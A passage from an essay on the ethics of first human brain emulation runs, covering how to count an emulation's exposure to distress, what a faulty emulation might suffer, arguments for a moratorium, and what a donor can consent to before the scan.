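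In one respect, an emulation is at less risk than a volunteer in a drug trial, because stopping the computer also stops the emulation and any distress. A drug stays in the body after the infusion ends, which is how a few minutes of TGN1412 led to weeks of illness. After stopping an emulation, the team can also go back to the original snapshot, which a fault during the run does not alter.

### How to count exposure

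The argument for brevity needs some way of comparing plans. A simple one is to multiply four quantities:

expected exposure = probability of distress × intensity × subjective time × number of instances

Suppose a team thinks an emulation has a 20 percent chance of being distressed throughout a single ten-minute run, at an intensity of 3 out of 10. The expected exposure is 0.2 × 3 × 10 × 1, or 6 units. The units mean very little because nobody has a scale for an emulation's distress, but the team can still use the formula to tell when one plan is several times worse than another.

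Clock time can mislead, because an emulation may run faster than a brain. Ten clock minutes at 100 times the speed of a brain are 1,000 subjective minutes, or 16.7 hours. An ethics committee that approved "a ten-minute run" without asking about speed could be approving most of a subjective day. Many short runs also add up. A thousand ten-minute runs at normal speed total 10,000 minutes, or 6.9 days, which is ten times the exposure of the single fast run if everything else is equal.

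The formula gives only an average, so its result can be the same whether the risks are independent or come from a shared fault. Suppose each of a thousand instances has a 1 percent chance of distress. If the chances are independent, about ten instances will suffer. If a single fault would affect every instance, there is a 99 percent chance that none suffers and a 1 percent chance that all thousand do. The expected exposure is the same in both cases, but a shared fault is much easier to contain because the first run can reveal it and the team can cancel the other 999.

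Lengthening the runs step by step adds little to the total running time. If a team runs an emulation for 1 second, then 10, then 100, then 1,000, the first three runs together last 111 seconds, about 11 percent of the length of the last one. A fault that causes distress from the first moment would then do so for one second instead of nearly 17 minutes, provided that someone notices it. Very large steps have a drawback, however, because a fault that starts in the 101st second would first appear in the longest run and could then continue for almost 15 minutes.

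### Whether identical repeats add up

The number of instances belongs in the formula only if each one adds to the harm. It seems obvious that each one does when the instances have different experiences, but less obvious when a computer runs the same snapshot with the same inputs and goes through exactly the same steps each time.

When two brains are in identical conscious states, there are either two separate experiences that are exactly alike, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Duplication, or only one experience that both brains produce, which he calls Unification. Bostrom defends Duplication by imagining someone about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. He finds it implausible that torturing somebody could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

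His other moral argument starts from the possibility that the universe is infinite. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so if Unification is true, nobody could ever cause a new pain. This argument is weaker than the torture case because an infinite universe is a problem for Duplication too. If the universe already contains infinitely many pains, one more doesn't increase the total. The torture case doesn't assume an infinite universe and is hard to answer.

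On Bostrom's account, the way engineers duplicate hardware to catch errors can affect how many streams of experience an emulation produces. If they double each logic gate and merge the outputs immediately, he would still count one stream, because neither set of gates can continue the computation on its own. He would count two if two complete computers ran the same emulation side by side. A team that did this for reliability would unintentionally start a second instance and double the exposure.

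In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) asks a similar question about good lives. He imagines Alice, a terminally ill woman of 21. Researchers scan her brain just before she dies, and can then either emulate the rest of her life N times, identically, or emulate N different people once each. "Replication futility" is the intuition that N identical lives for Alice are worth no more than one. "Replication inferiority" is the intuition only that they are worth less than one life each for N different people. Kent does not settle the matter, but he finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. He sees little reason to care whether the copies run at the same time or one after another.

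Kent's argument also covers copies that differ slightly. He reasons that if a second identical life adds nothing, a second life in which one patch of colour briefly looks different can add very little. Tiny rounding differences soon give two runs different spikes, so strict Unification might not apply to them at all, but Kent's version could.

However, it would be a mistake to use Kent's intuitions to discount suffering, because he assumes that the repeated lives are good ones. A billion Alices seems wrong partly because of the lack of variety, but variety doesn't comfort someone in pain. A thousand people with the same toothache are no better off than a thousand people with different toothaches. Kent considers the possibility that replication is futile because all the copies share a single experience. Replication futility would then extend to pain, but this is Unification again, and the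 torture case is an objection to it.

A team would rarely need an exact repeat, because it would produce the same data. The main use would be to record something the team had not stored the first time. If the team is unsure whether a repeat does harm, it can weight each view by its probability. Suppose it gives a 20 percent chance to Duplication, the view that each identical run adds a separate experience, and 80 percent to Unification, the view that identical runs produce only one experience between them. A thousand identical runs then count as 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 201 runs. Even a team that strongly favours Unification should therefore treat the thousand runs as about 200 times as bad as one. Counting every run in full is simpler and more cautious.

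### What brevity cannot do

A short run can still be terrible. The exposure formula multiplies time by intensity, and the plan limits only time. One minute at an intensity of 10 counts the same as ten minutes at an intensity of 1, but some people would say the intense minute is worse, because they think extreme suffering matters more than any amount of mild discomfort.

Short runs could increase the total harm if the worst part comes at the start. An emulation might wake confused and frightened and then calm down. Suppose the first minute has an intensity of 9 and every later minute an intensity of 1. One run of 100 minutes adds up to 108. Ten separate runs of ten minutes, each started afresh from the snapshot, add up to 180 because the bad minute happens ten times. Pausing a run and resuming it later would avoid this, unless being resumed is frightening too.

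The other weakness of brief runs is that they miss faults that develop slowly. A thousand ten-minute runs from the same snapshot add up to nearly a week of subjective time, but they don't show what would happen after the tenth minute. Drug trials have missed slow harms in the same way. Attarwala describes a pilot study of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, which treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, a patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but seven more developed severe liver damage, and five of them died.

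The trial of BIA 10-2474 in France shows how repetition can cause harm. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and colleagues, compares the trial's protocol with what the researchers did. The researchers gave volunteers single doses of up to 100 milligrams, then moved on to daily doses. In January 2016, on the fifth day of taking 50 milligrams a day, one man developed blurred vision and a severe headache. He died a week later. The other volunteers in his group received their next dose the morning after he went to hospital. The protocol's rule on severe reactions required a halt only if at least four of the six people taking the drug had the same reaction.

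Like a volunteer on daily doses, an emulation that a team pauses and resumes may seem fine in every session while drift builds up across them. So a good result from a ten-minute run supports another ten-minute run much better than it supports an hour. This is consistent with the argument for brevity, which is only for using the shortest run that yields the needed information. But to learn about the second week, a team must run the emulation for more than a week, and it needs separate evidence before it takes that risk.

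### Animals, parts of brains, and waiting

A team could learn a lot by emulating animals before it emulates any human. Scientists can record from a living mouse, scan its brain afterwards and compare the emulation with the recordings. The comparison could reveal bad learning rules, numerical errors and many kinds of runaway firing. The animals might suffer too, so testing on them would reduce the risk to humans partly by moving it to mice.

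But both TGN1412 and fialuridine looked safe in animals. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers use animal data to choose human doses, attributes both failures to differences between species. TGN1412 activates a receptor found on a type of human T cell, and that receptor is distributed differently in monkeys. Fialuridine enters human mitochondria through a transporter specific to humans. A mouse emulation could likewise work perfectly and still fail to reveal a mistake in some property that only human neurons have. It also can't report problems such as repetitive thoughts. Small anomalies may deserve more attention than a general verdict of "safe". Attarwala reproduces a list of lessons from TGN1412, one of which is that a low-level release of immune signals in the monkeys should have made the researchers more cautious.

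Running parts of an emulated human brain would help find faults specific to human brains, much like the tests on human cells that the Royal Statistical Society wanted before trials of drugs like TGN1412. A patch of emulated human cortex can show whether its neurons fire at normal rates, and it is very unlikely to be a person. Testing a larger part reveals more, but it is less certain that the part isn't a person, since children with only one hemisphere are people.

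The case for waiting is stronger here than in medicine. Patients may die while researchers wait for a safer drug, but a snapshot lasts as long as someone keeps the data intact, and an emulation that nobody has started isn't suffering. Each year of progress in neuroscience before the first run could make distress less likely. Waiting would mainly hurt people who would benefit from the research and donors who hoped to wake up while their families were still alive.

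Some faults appear only in a whole brain, so waiting alone would never reveal them, and there would still have to be a first run at some point. Other people might not wait either. Rothblatt expects the first mindclones to arise with little or no formal ethical protection, because regulators will see "just code" and won't believe there is anyone to protect. That can be a reason for careful people to go first, but only if it would change what careless people do. A team that justifies an early run this way should be able to explain how its results would prevent or improve someone else's run.

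## What an emulation could suffer during a run

Nobody knows what, if anything, a faulty emulation would feel. The best guide is what people report when illness, injury or drugs cut off their movement, sensation or memory, because an accurate emulation would start out working like a human brain. These reports give some idea of which experiences are worst, but very little evidence of how likely an emulation is to have them.

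### Being unable to move or speak

An emulation could think clearly but be unable to act. Its motor neurons might fire normally while the software that turns their activity into speech or movement fails. Something similar happens to surgical patients who wake up during an operation but can't move because they have been given a muscle relaxant.

About 36 percent of patients who are aware under general anaesthesia report some pain, according to *Awareness Among the Patients Under General Anesthesia*, and a few describe it as excruciating. But in Britain's national audit of such cases, paralysis distressed patients more than pain did, as the anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit (2025) reports in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. They recognised pain, but being unable to move was new to them, and some felt entombed. Awareness occurred in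 about 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without one. Only patients who had received the relaxant suffered psychological trauma afterwards.

Pandit's explanation is that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, a copy goes to the cortex, which compares it with sensory feedback. If the two match, the cortex has little to do, but if nothing has moved, the mismatch rouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands that also fail. This is a hypothesis, but it suggests that a crude simulated body could make an emulation suffer. If a human emulation's body responded to only a few of the brain's commands, as the body of Eon's virtual fly does, most of the emulation's attempts to move would fail, and it would have no anaesthetic to dull the experience.

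People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, are awake and can think but can move little except their eyes. Surveys have found that many long-term patients call themselves happy, although those who are coping best may be more likely to answer. These patients have had months to adjust, and most can communicate by blinking or looking at letters. An emulation in a ten-minute run would have no time to adjust and might have no way to communicate, so the surgical patients are probably the better comparison.

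### Pain without an injury, and missing sensation

An emulation has no tissue to injure, but people can feel pain without an injury. Many amputees feel pain in the missing limb, and a stroke in the thalamus, which relays sensation to the cortex, can cause burning pain in healthy skin. An emulation might feel something similar if modellers made the synapses in its pain pathways too strong. These cases are a weaker guide to how bad the pain would be, because phantom pain affects one part of the body, while a wrong setting for a whole cell type could affect all of it.

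The opposite fault is too little sensation. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles, gloves, and cardboard cuffs that reached beyond their fingertips. Most gave up within a few days, and many hallucinated or had trouble thinking. Yet plenty of people find an hour in a dark flotation tank relaxing. How long the experience lasts and whether people can leave probably explain much of the difference. A brief run would limit the time, but an emulation couldn't leave.

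Even in a flotation tank, people can feel themselves breathe. A few patients have lost their sense of touch below the neck and can't feel where their limbs are. Some of them describe feeling disembodied, even though they still have normal sensation in the face. Nobody has reported what it is like to lose all bodily sensation at once. An emulation in that state might be calm, terrified or unconscious.

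### Confusion, panic and lost memories

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that often affects older people after surgery and patients in intensive care. Their attention comes and goes, and they may see things that aren't there or believe that the nurses want to kill them. Some remember nothing afterwards, and others remember it with horror for years. An emulation with the wrong balance of neuromodulators might wake up like this, and its last memory could be of going under anaesthesia before a fatal scan. Even if the team had briefed the donor thoroughly, a delirious emulation couldn't hold on to what it knew. Delirium in patients usually lifts as doctors treat the cause, but an emulation run for ten minutes could be delirious the whole time.

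Missing old memories might not upset an emulation until it noticed the gap. A failure to store new memories could be worse. People with transient global amnesia can't form lasting memories for several hours. They know who they are, but they ask the same questions every few minutes, and many are anxious. An emulation with this fault could learn that it was an emulation and that its donor was dead, forget this, and go through the same distress many times, even in a single run.

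### Why distress could go unnoticed

The law professor Henry Greely, whose paper on laboratory substitutes for human brains was discussed in Discover, points out that something without a body can't show pain as people and animals do. An emulation may have a simulated face and voice, but the fault that causes its distress could also disable both. Doctors sometimes take weeks or months to realise that a locked-in patient is conscious.

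Even someone who can signal may not do so. Pandit describes a technique in which the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one forearm before giving the muscle relaxant, so that the patient can still move that hand. Studies consistently find that patients don't use the hand to alert anyone, but some move their fingers when asked. An emulation team should therefore ask questions throughout a run rather than wait for a complaint.

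Estimates of how often patients are aware under anaesthesia also seem to depend on whether anyone asks them. The British audit, which relied on patients coming forward, put it at 1 in 19,000 anaesthetics, according to *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* (Sandhu and Dash, 2009) gives 1 or 2 in 1,000, 19 to 38 times as many. The psychological symptoms can take between 7 and 243 days to appear, according to *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness*, and their median duration is 4.4 to 5.6 years. Doctors know about these harms because the patients lived long enough to describe them, but a team that deletes an emulation after ten minutes will get no later report from it.

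Observers could also think an emulation is suffering when it isn't. After some strokes, people burst into tears without feeling sad. An emulation with a similar fault might scream without being in pain, and a trained speech component might produce the words "I'm in pain" when nothing in the brain model corresponds to them. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics goes further, arguing that computers have no moral status if they can only simulate consciousness, as Searle held.

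Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain would start to yield "philosophically relevant information". Its answer about consciousness would be weak evidence, because an accurate copy of a donor who believed they were conscious would say yes whether or not Searle was right. Its answer about pain would be more useful, because if emulations can be conscious at all, one that says it is in pain and has matching neural activity is probably in pain.

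### What full access to its neural activity would add

Engineers could record every simulated neuron, which no doctor can do with a patient. The most valuable use of these recordings would be to detect an emulation that is trying to speak and failing, because the team could see its speech areas sending commands even if no sound came out. Neurologists have done a cruder version of this by asking apparently unconscious patients to imagine playing tennis. In some of them, a brain scanner picked up the same activity as in healthy volunteers.

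Detecting distress itself is harder because it requires knowing which patterns of activity indicate distress. That knowledge comes from living brains and may not apply to a faulty copy. Anaesthetists have run into this problem with a monitor that converts brain waves into a score, where lower numbers are supposed to mean deeper anaesthesia. Guidance lists scores of 55 to 60 as suitable for surgery. Pandit reports that volunteers who were paralysed but awake scored as low as 44, possibly because part of the signal normally comes from muscle tone, which they lacked. An emulation would lack many more of the bodily features that a measure of distress might rely on.

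A toy calculation shows how much the accuracy of a distress detector matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an emulation is in distress, and the detector catches 95 percent of cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of runs without distress. If the alarm stays silent, the chance of distress falls to about 1.4 percent. If the detector catches only half of the cases in a faulty emulation, the chance after a silent alarm is about 12 percent. The team would have no independent way to find out whether the detector was catching 95 percent of cases or only half.

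### Sandberg's rule and virtual painkillers

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat virtual animals. Under this principle, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly unless there is evidence against this. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as wrong as pinching a real mouse's tail. Sandberg told Live Science that a human emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's.

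The rule is a good starting point, and it settles who bears the burden of proof. But a faulty emulation may not have the same mental properties as its original. The emulation of a healthy, calm donor could be in severe pain, so the team should treat it like a patient who may be seriously ill. Sandberg himself allows for something like this in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, where he suggests that software might experience something worse than suffering.

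In the same interview he describes two signs that an animal emulation is not conscious. One is electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's, which would mean the copy was not close at all. The other is activity like an epileptic seizure, which would suggest that there was probably no consciousness, though he adds that this is getting closer to something worrying. The worry is justified, because although a seizure that spreads through the whole brain normally abolishes consciousness in people, one that stays in a single region may not, and it can cause intense fear. People also tend to be confused when they regain consciousness. Seizure-like activity is therefore a reason to halt a run, and it would be reckless to continue on the assumption that the emulation is unconscious.

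Sandberg also proposes virtual painkillers, which he thinks could work far better than real ones because engineers can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This might spoil the experiment, depending on where in the emulation they remove the signals.

Leaving pain signals out of the simulated body has almost no drawbacks, because a donor lying comfortably in bed would receive few of them anyway and the brain model stays the same. Some people are born without working pain nerves, and their minds are otherwise ordinary, which suggests that the brain doesn't need these signals to function. But leaving them out wouldn't prevent pain that starts in the brain model, which is the kind a modelling error is most likely to cause.

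Blocking that pain means changing the brain model. The brain has no single pain centre, and the regions that make pain unpleasant also help direct attention and motivate action. If the team silenced those regions and the emulation then seemed apathetic, nobody could tell whether the scan or the silencing had caused it. Simulating a known drug such as morphine would be better, since doctors know how it affects people, but it would work properly only if the team had modelled the relevant receptors correctly.

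A painkiller can also hide the fault that the run was meant to find. The team could start with the painkiller on and check the recordings for abnormal activity in the pain pathways, then reduce the dose in later runs if there was none. This gives up some information for safety, which seems clearly worth it for a first run, since a study of memory or speech doesn't need a subject who can feel agony.

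The more serious limitation is that painkillers don't treat panic or the feeling of entombment. A badly chosen one might only stop the emulation from showing distress. Anaesthetists once used what Pandit calls the Liverpool technique, now discredited, which relied on heavy doses of muscle relaxant and less of the drugs that cause unconsciousness. Motionless patients were easy to mistake for unconscious ones. It would also be easy to mistake a quiet emulation for an unconscious one.

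### The argument for a moratorium

Perhaps nobody should make an artificial mind without a reliable way to tell whether it is suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger set out an early version of this view in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013). His *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

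Metzinger starts from the claim that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day greatly outnumber people, so a mistake could cause what he calls an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast and perhaps irreversible increase in experiences that the machines would avoid if they could. Scientists can't calculate this risk because they have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and Metzinger thinks it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. His proposed ban could end early or continue after 2050, depending on what research into suffering finds.

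He also gives four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that it wants to end, and experience those states as simply real, without being able to step back from them. Removing any one of these would prevent suffering, and he hopes that engineers might design machines that lack one. An emulation team can't easily do this, because human donors meet all four conditions and an emulation that didn't would be a poor copy.

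Sander Beckers, in *AAAI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Anyone who thinks that an AI could be far more intelligent than any human, and that it could suffer, has no good reason to deny that it could suffer far more than any human. Humanity can be certain of avoiding this by never building a conscious AI, whereas no acceptable policy can rule out extreme human suffering. Beckers adds that preventing suffering matters more than creating pleasure. For example, it would be wrong to press a button that has an even chance of breaking a stranger's leg or healing someone else's. Beckers therefore concludes that the possible pleasures of AIs and benefits to people don't justify the risk.

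John Basl takes a more moderate view in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*. He sees nothing intrinsically wrong with creating a conscious being, but thinks there should be a presumption against it when there is a sufficient risk that the being's interests matter morally and that people will mistreat it. Adequate protections could overcome this presumption. Basl regards such beings as research subjects, and an emulation would also be one under the proposal for brief runs.

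### Whether consent and brevity answer it

A single ten-minute run would break Metzinger's ban, which has no exception for small experiments, but his reasons for the ban apply much less strongly to a run this small. Ten minutes of distress in one emulation would be terrible for it, but would not be the explosion of suffering that the ban is meant to prevent.

Beckers's argument also weakens at this scale. To explain why it is acceptable to have children, who will certainly suffer to some extent, he relies partly on the "astronomical difference" between their suffering and what an AI might endure. One emulation running for ten subjective minutes can't suffer that much unless its distress is unimaginably intense. But he warns that if an experiment goes wrong for a few seconds, a fast enough AI could experience years of suffering, which is another reason to set the limit in subjective time.

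A fixed time limit helps even with suffering that nobody notices, because the run ends regardless. Close observation offers no such guarantee, because a team may watch a run intently and still misread it, just as the anaesthetists' monitor gave wrong readings for the awake volunteers.

Keeping a run brief doesn't limit what happens after it succeeds. The team would then have a working snapshot and a method that others could copy. Beckers imagines an attraction where visitors pay to electrocute an uploaded copy of an executed murderer. Each visitor also receives a keychain containing another copy, which endlessly experiences the execution. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but it needs only one stolen snapshot and cheap enough hardware. Metzinger's worry about irreversible consequences therefore applies more to the data and know-how than to the run itself. To answer it, a team would have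 to explain how it will keep the snapshot secure and why its success won't lead to millions of careless runs.

Consent does less than brevity to limit suffering. It does not limit how many emulations could suffer, since a donor could agree to a million copies as easily as to one. It is relevant, however, to Metzinger's distinction between risks that a conscious system accepts and risks that others impose on it. He imagines a machine waking to discover that its makers see it as an interchangeable research tool. An emulation that remembers volunteering might be less shocked, though it could still feel wronged.

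A ban that ended in 2050 might expire before anyone could attempt a human emulation, which the Allen Institute expects to take a few decades. If animal emulations could be conscious, the ban would mainly stop those, which should come first, and the first human run would then have less evidence behind it. Metzinger acknowledges that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first creates it.

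### Dependence on the operator

Even an emulation that feels well depends on its operator for everything. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something that only the other can provide and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that they are less vulnerable if there are more independent providers, if the need is less important, or if rules limit the provider's discretion. An early emulation would be highly vulnerable on all three counts, because it needs computing power to exist, only one team can supply it, and there may be no law to stop the team from switching it off or altering its moods. Chomanski compares it to a very small child, except that it has an adult's mind and may never grow out of its dependence.

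Chomanski tests whether it is wrong to create such a being with two thought experiments. In GENIE 1, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with good prospects. If Balthasar accepts, the genie will also implant a device that lets him change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Everyone always does what justice requires, so Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept. GENIE 2 is the same except that people are selfish and often enjoy cruelty, and accepting would clearly be wrong. The child is equally vulnerable in both cases, but only in the second are people likely to abuse their power over the child. Chomanski concludes that creating emulations is acceptable only to the extent that institutions can prevent such abuse.

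However, regulators are no more virtuous than scientists. Chomanski argues that interest groups could take over a licensing system, that several studies found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and that there is little solid evidence that ethics committees protect research subjects. He prefers competition between protection agencies. Emulations would earn money to pay an agency and could switch to another if it served them badly. Rival agencies would look for mistreated emulations because each one is a potential customer.

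Competing agencies might work in a society with many emulations, but they don't fit the first project. An emulation that exists for ten minutes can't earn a living or compare agencies. It couldn't leave either, because there may be no other computer able and ready to run it. One client also couldn't support several competing firms. Chomanski suggests in a footnote that if an emulation is the same person as the donor, the donor could sign up with an agency before the scan. That would solve the payment problem, but the emulation still couldn't switch if the agency let it down.

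His evidence against central oversight is also too weak to support his conclusion. A lack of proof that ethics committees work doesn't show that they fail, and nobody has any evidence about protection agencies for emulations. He admits that competition could also go wrong, for instance if countries weakened their definitions of abuse to attract research.

His more basic point, that nobody should hold unchecked power over an emulation, holds even without a market. A first project could divide the power among three independent organisations. The laboratory would run the computer, an outside body would hold the encryption key to the snapshot, and a guardian would watch the recordings and could pause the run at any moment. All three would have to agree before a run could start. The guardian's funding and reputation should not depend on the project's success, or it would have the same reasons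 as the laboratory to overlook a bad sign.

For animal emulations, which can't hire anyone, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on an abused emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. This may suit a brief human run better than his market does. A court couldn't act within ten minutes, but the threat of a lawsuit might make a laboratory more careful beforehand, and its insurer would want to see the safety plan. The threat works only if outsiders can learn what happened, so the guardian would need to keep its own copy of the recordings. Chomanski expects secrecy to be difficult because emulation takes so many staff and so much equipment, but a ten-minute run would be much easier to hide than one that lasted for years.

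## What a volunteer can consent to before the scan

A donor has to consent before anyone knows how the experiment will go. Research ethics has detailed rules for valid consent. A first donor could meet some of them about as well as a volunteer in a drug trial does, but a donor who dies in the scan could not withdraw afterward.

### What the rules require

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024, is the main international statement of principles for medical research on people. In the United States, many government departments share a regulation called the Common Rule, whose section on consent appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The contents list of eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* shows that this section was still in force in June 2026. Under both the Declaration and the Common Rule, researchers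 must give volunteers the information they need, help them understand it, and leave them free to refuse or withdraw without pressure. Volunteers who decide for themselves must also have capacity, meaning they can weigh up the choice and reach a decision.

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal department conducts or sponsors (eCFR), so a start-up spending its own money might fall outside it. The rule also defines a human subject as a living individual, so a donor who is dead when the scan begins is not a subject, and the rule would not stop a team from scanning the brain and starting an emulation. The Declaration is broader because it covers research on human material or data traceable to a particular person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) suggests that research on an emulation would arguably fall under the Declaration for that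 reason.

### Which requirements a first donor could meet

Unknown risks do not make consent invalid. Under the Common Rule, researchers must describe the risks they can reasonably foresee and, where appropriate, warn that there may be others they can't. People who join the first human trial of a new drug consent on this basis. An emulation team could describe many possible harms, such as seizures, paralysis, delirium and lost memories, but it couldn't say how likely any of them was. It should also be frank about the state of the technology. Carboncopies (2025), a nonprofit devoted to brain emulation, said in December that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

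An explanation given to volunteers could easily leave out that engineers will probably build several versions of the model, start each one, keep the best and discard the others. A donor who agreed to "a ten-minute run" might be horrified to learn that forty earlier versions would each run for a minute. Carboncopies lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems.

Making sure volunteers understand the experiment is harder than giving them the facts. Under the Common Rule, a consent form has to help people see why they might or might not want to take part, not just list facts. Researchers can check some of this understanding by asking volunteers to explain the plan in their own words. A volunteer should be able to say that the scan will kill them, that the run will last ten minutes, and that philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be them. No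 test can establish that the volunteer knows what waking up as an emulation would be like. People do agree to other things they can't imagine beforehand, such as having a child or losing a leg, but they can talk to someone who has been through it, and the first volunteers can't.

A healthy adult would rarely lack the capacity to consent. A dying adult may be depressed or delirious, and someone with dementia may lose capacity before they are ready to die. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) argues for brain preservation as a hospital procedure, partly through a story about a patient who learns in 2030 that he has early Alzheimer's disease. He sets a date two years ahead for surgeons to end his life by preserving his brain. He wants to enjoy the months he has left, but if he waited much longer, he would lose both the memories he wants to save and the ability to consent.

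Pressure can be a problem even when nobody makes a threat. Hayworth's character first suspects that an emulation would be "just a copy" of him. His co-workers, who would love to become emulations, discuss it with him for hours until he shares their enthusiasm. Hayworth presents this as a man coming to accept a good idea, but an ethics committee would want him to spend time with a skeptic as well. Money is another source of pressure. Buben's *Dying to Live* (2023) gives the price of full-body preservation at Alcor, an Arizona cryonics company, as $200,000. Someone who badly wants preservation and can't afford it could find it hard to refuse a project that offered it free to donors.

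Under the Common Rule, a volunteer may withdraw from a study at any time without penalty, and a living donor could do so until the fatal procedure begins. After that, the donor can't exercise this right, though the emulation might claim it. Other research has a similar problem. Feygin and colleagues point out that people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project couldn't later remove it from the public database. That matters much less, because a DNA sequence can't suffer.

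### Preserving, scanning and running

A volunteer could sign one consent form without realizing that it covers three decisions: to have the brain preserved, to have it scanned, and to have an emulation run. Each has a different irreversible effect. Preserving a living patient's brain ends the patient's life but keeps the tissue. Scanning destroys the tissue, so anything the scanner fails to record is lost. Running the emulation leaves the saved scan unchanged, but nobody can undo what the emulation goes through.

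Decades may pass between preservation and emulation. In Hayworth's story, surgeons preserve a character's brain in 2032, and he wakes in 2098, when uploading is so routine that healthy people choose it. He agreed to be woken once the technology worked. Someone with that hope has a good reason to refuse to be the first emulation. If a team took his brain out of storage in 2060 for a ten-minute trial, it would be doing something he never chose, even if he had signed a form that mentioned "whole brain emulation".

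An early scan could harm him even more than an early run. In the story, scientists find that they can't reliably decode some types of memory from wiring alone, so robotic surgeons stain the brain to reveal certain ion channels before they scan it. A team scanning him in 2060 might not know to use the stain, and by 2098 there would be no brain left to rescan.

Hayworth proposes independent checks on each preserved brain, in reply to the worry that nobody can protect patients when success is decades away. In his story, an outside organisation repeatedly cools the body to −130 °C and rewarms it, takes tiny samples of the brain with a needle, examines them under an electron microscope and reports to the hospital, the spouse, the regulator and the insurer. These checks are a good idea, but they cover only preservation. An emulation made from a perfectly preserved brain could still be in agony.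 Hayworth also mentions in passing that a more detailed scan would mean less "parameter tuning" after revival. A poorer scan would therefore mean more time spent adjusting the emulation's brain, possibly while it was awake, and a donor would surely want to know that.

Under the Common Rule, a person can give "broad consent" for researchers to store identifiable samples or information, even indefinitely, and use them in studies that nobody has planned yet. The researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies they go on to do. Unless they will tell the volunteer about each study, they must also warn that the volunteer might have refused some of them. Broad consent seems reasonable for storing a brain, and perhaps for mapping its anatomy. It suits running an emulation badly, because a run might create someone who could be hurt, while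 ordinary research on stored samples doesn't.

It would be better for donors to sign three documents on different days, so that they could agree to preservation and refuse the rest. Some people would happily donate their brains for mapping but would hate the thought of anyone running the emulation. If a donor left no instruction about running an emulation, the team should treat that as a refusal.

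### What a donor can usefully specify

A donor's instructions are useful only if someone else can tell whether the team has followed them. The numbers in this table are examples.

| Subject | Too vague | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "A short run" | At most ten subjective minutes |
| Number | "Initial tests" | At most five runs, one at a time, counting trial versions of the model |
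| Speed | "Normal speed" | Never faster than a biological brain |
| Stopping | "Stop if it suffers" | Stop if it asks to stop, shows seizure-like activity or doesn't respond for 30 seconds |
| Ending | "End it respectfully" | Pause and save the latest state; delete only if the guardian agrees |
| Snapshot | "Store it securely" | Two named organisations hold it jointly; no sales, extra copies or merging |
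| Expiry | Nothing | No run after 2080 without a new ethical review |

An emulation's speed affects its ability to converse with people outside as well as its total exposure. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal properly with them. An emulation as slow as the Fudan simulation would hear a one-minute answer to its question as a burst of noise unless the team slowed the recording. Sandberg also warned of disputes over who owns a brain scan and of illegal copies.

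*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) shows why a donor might want the ban on merging. In its example, a company scans thousands of eager volunteers and builds one emulation, Emma, many of whose settings are averages across their brains. Emma's thinking is incoherent at first. It comes to resemble dreaming or psychosis only after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and becomes consistent after about another million. A donor who limited runs of "my emulation" to ten minutes would have no say over Emma, because she isn't an emulation of any one person.

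No list will cover everything, as doctors know from advance directives, in which people write down what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. These directives are often vague, or describe a different illness from the one the patient gets. A common remedy is to name a person who can interpret the directive. Over 66 years that person may well die too, so a donor would need an organisation that must appoint successors. The donor could let the organisation shorten or cancel a run but never extend one. This works well unless the emulation asks for more time, because it is unclear whether the donor's instructions bind the emulation at all.

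Under the Common Rule, a consent form can't release researchers from liability for negligence. An ethics committee wouldn't approve an experiment that kills a healthy person, even if that person agreed to it.

Carboncopies is writing an Ethics Framework that covers researchers' responsibilities over time, informed consent and fair access for patients, partly because AI developers had often considered ethics only after releasing their technology. The public can submit concerns to its ethics team through *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*, but the page does not include a model consent form. A framework for patients would also need changes before it suited a first donor, who would be a research subject with little prospect of benefit.

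### Dying volunteers

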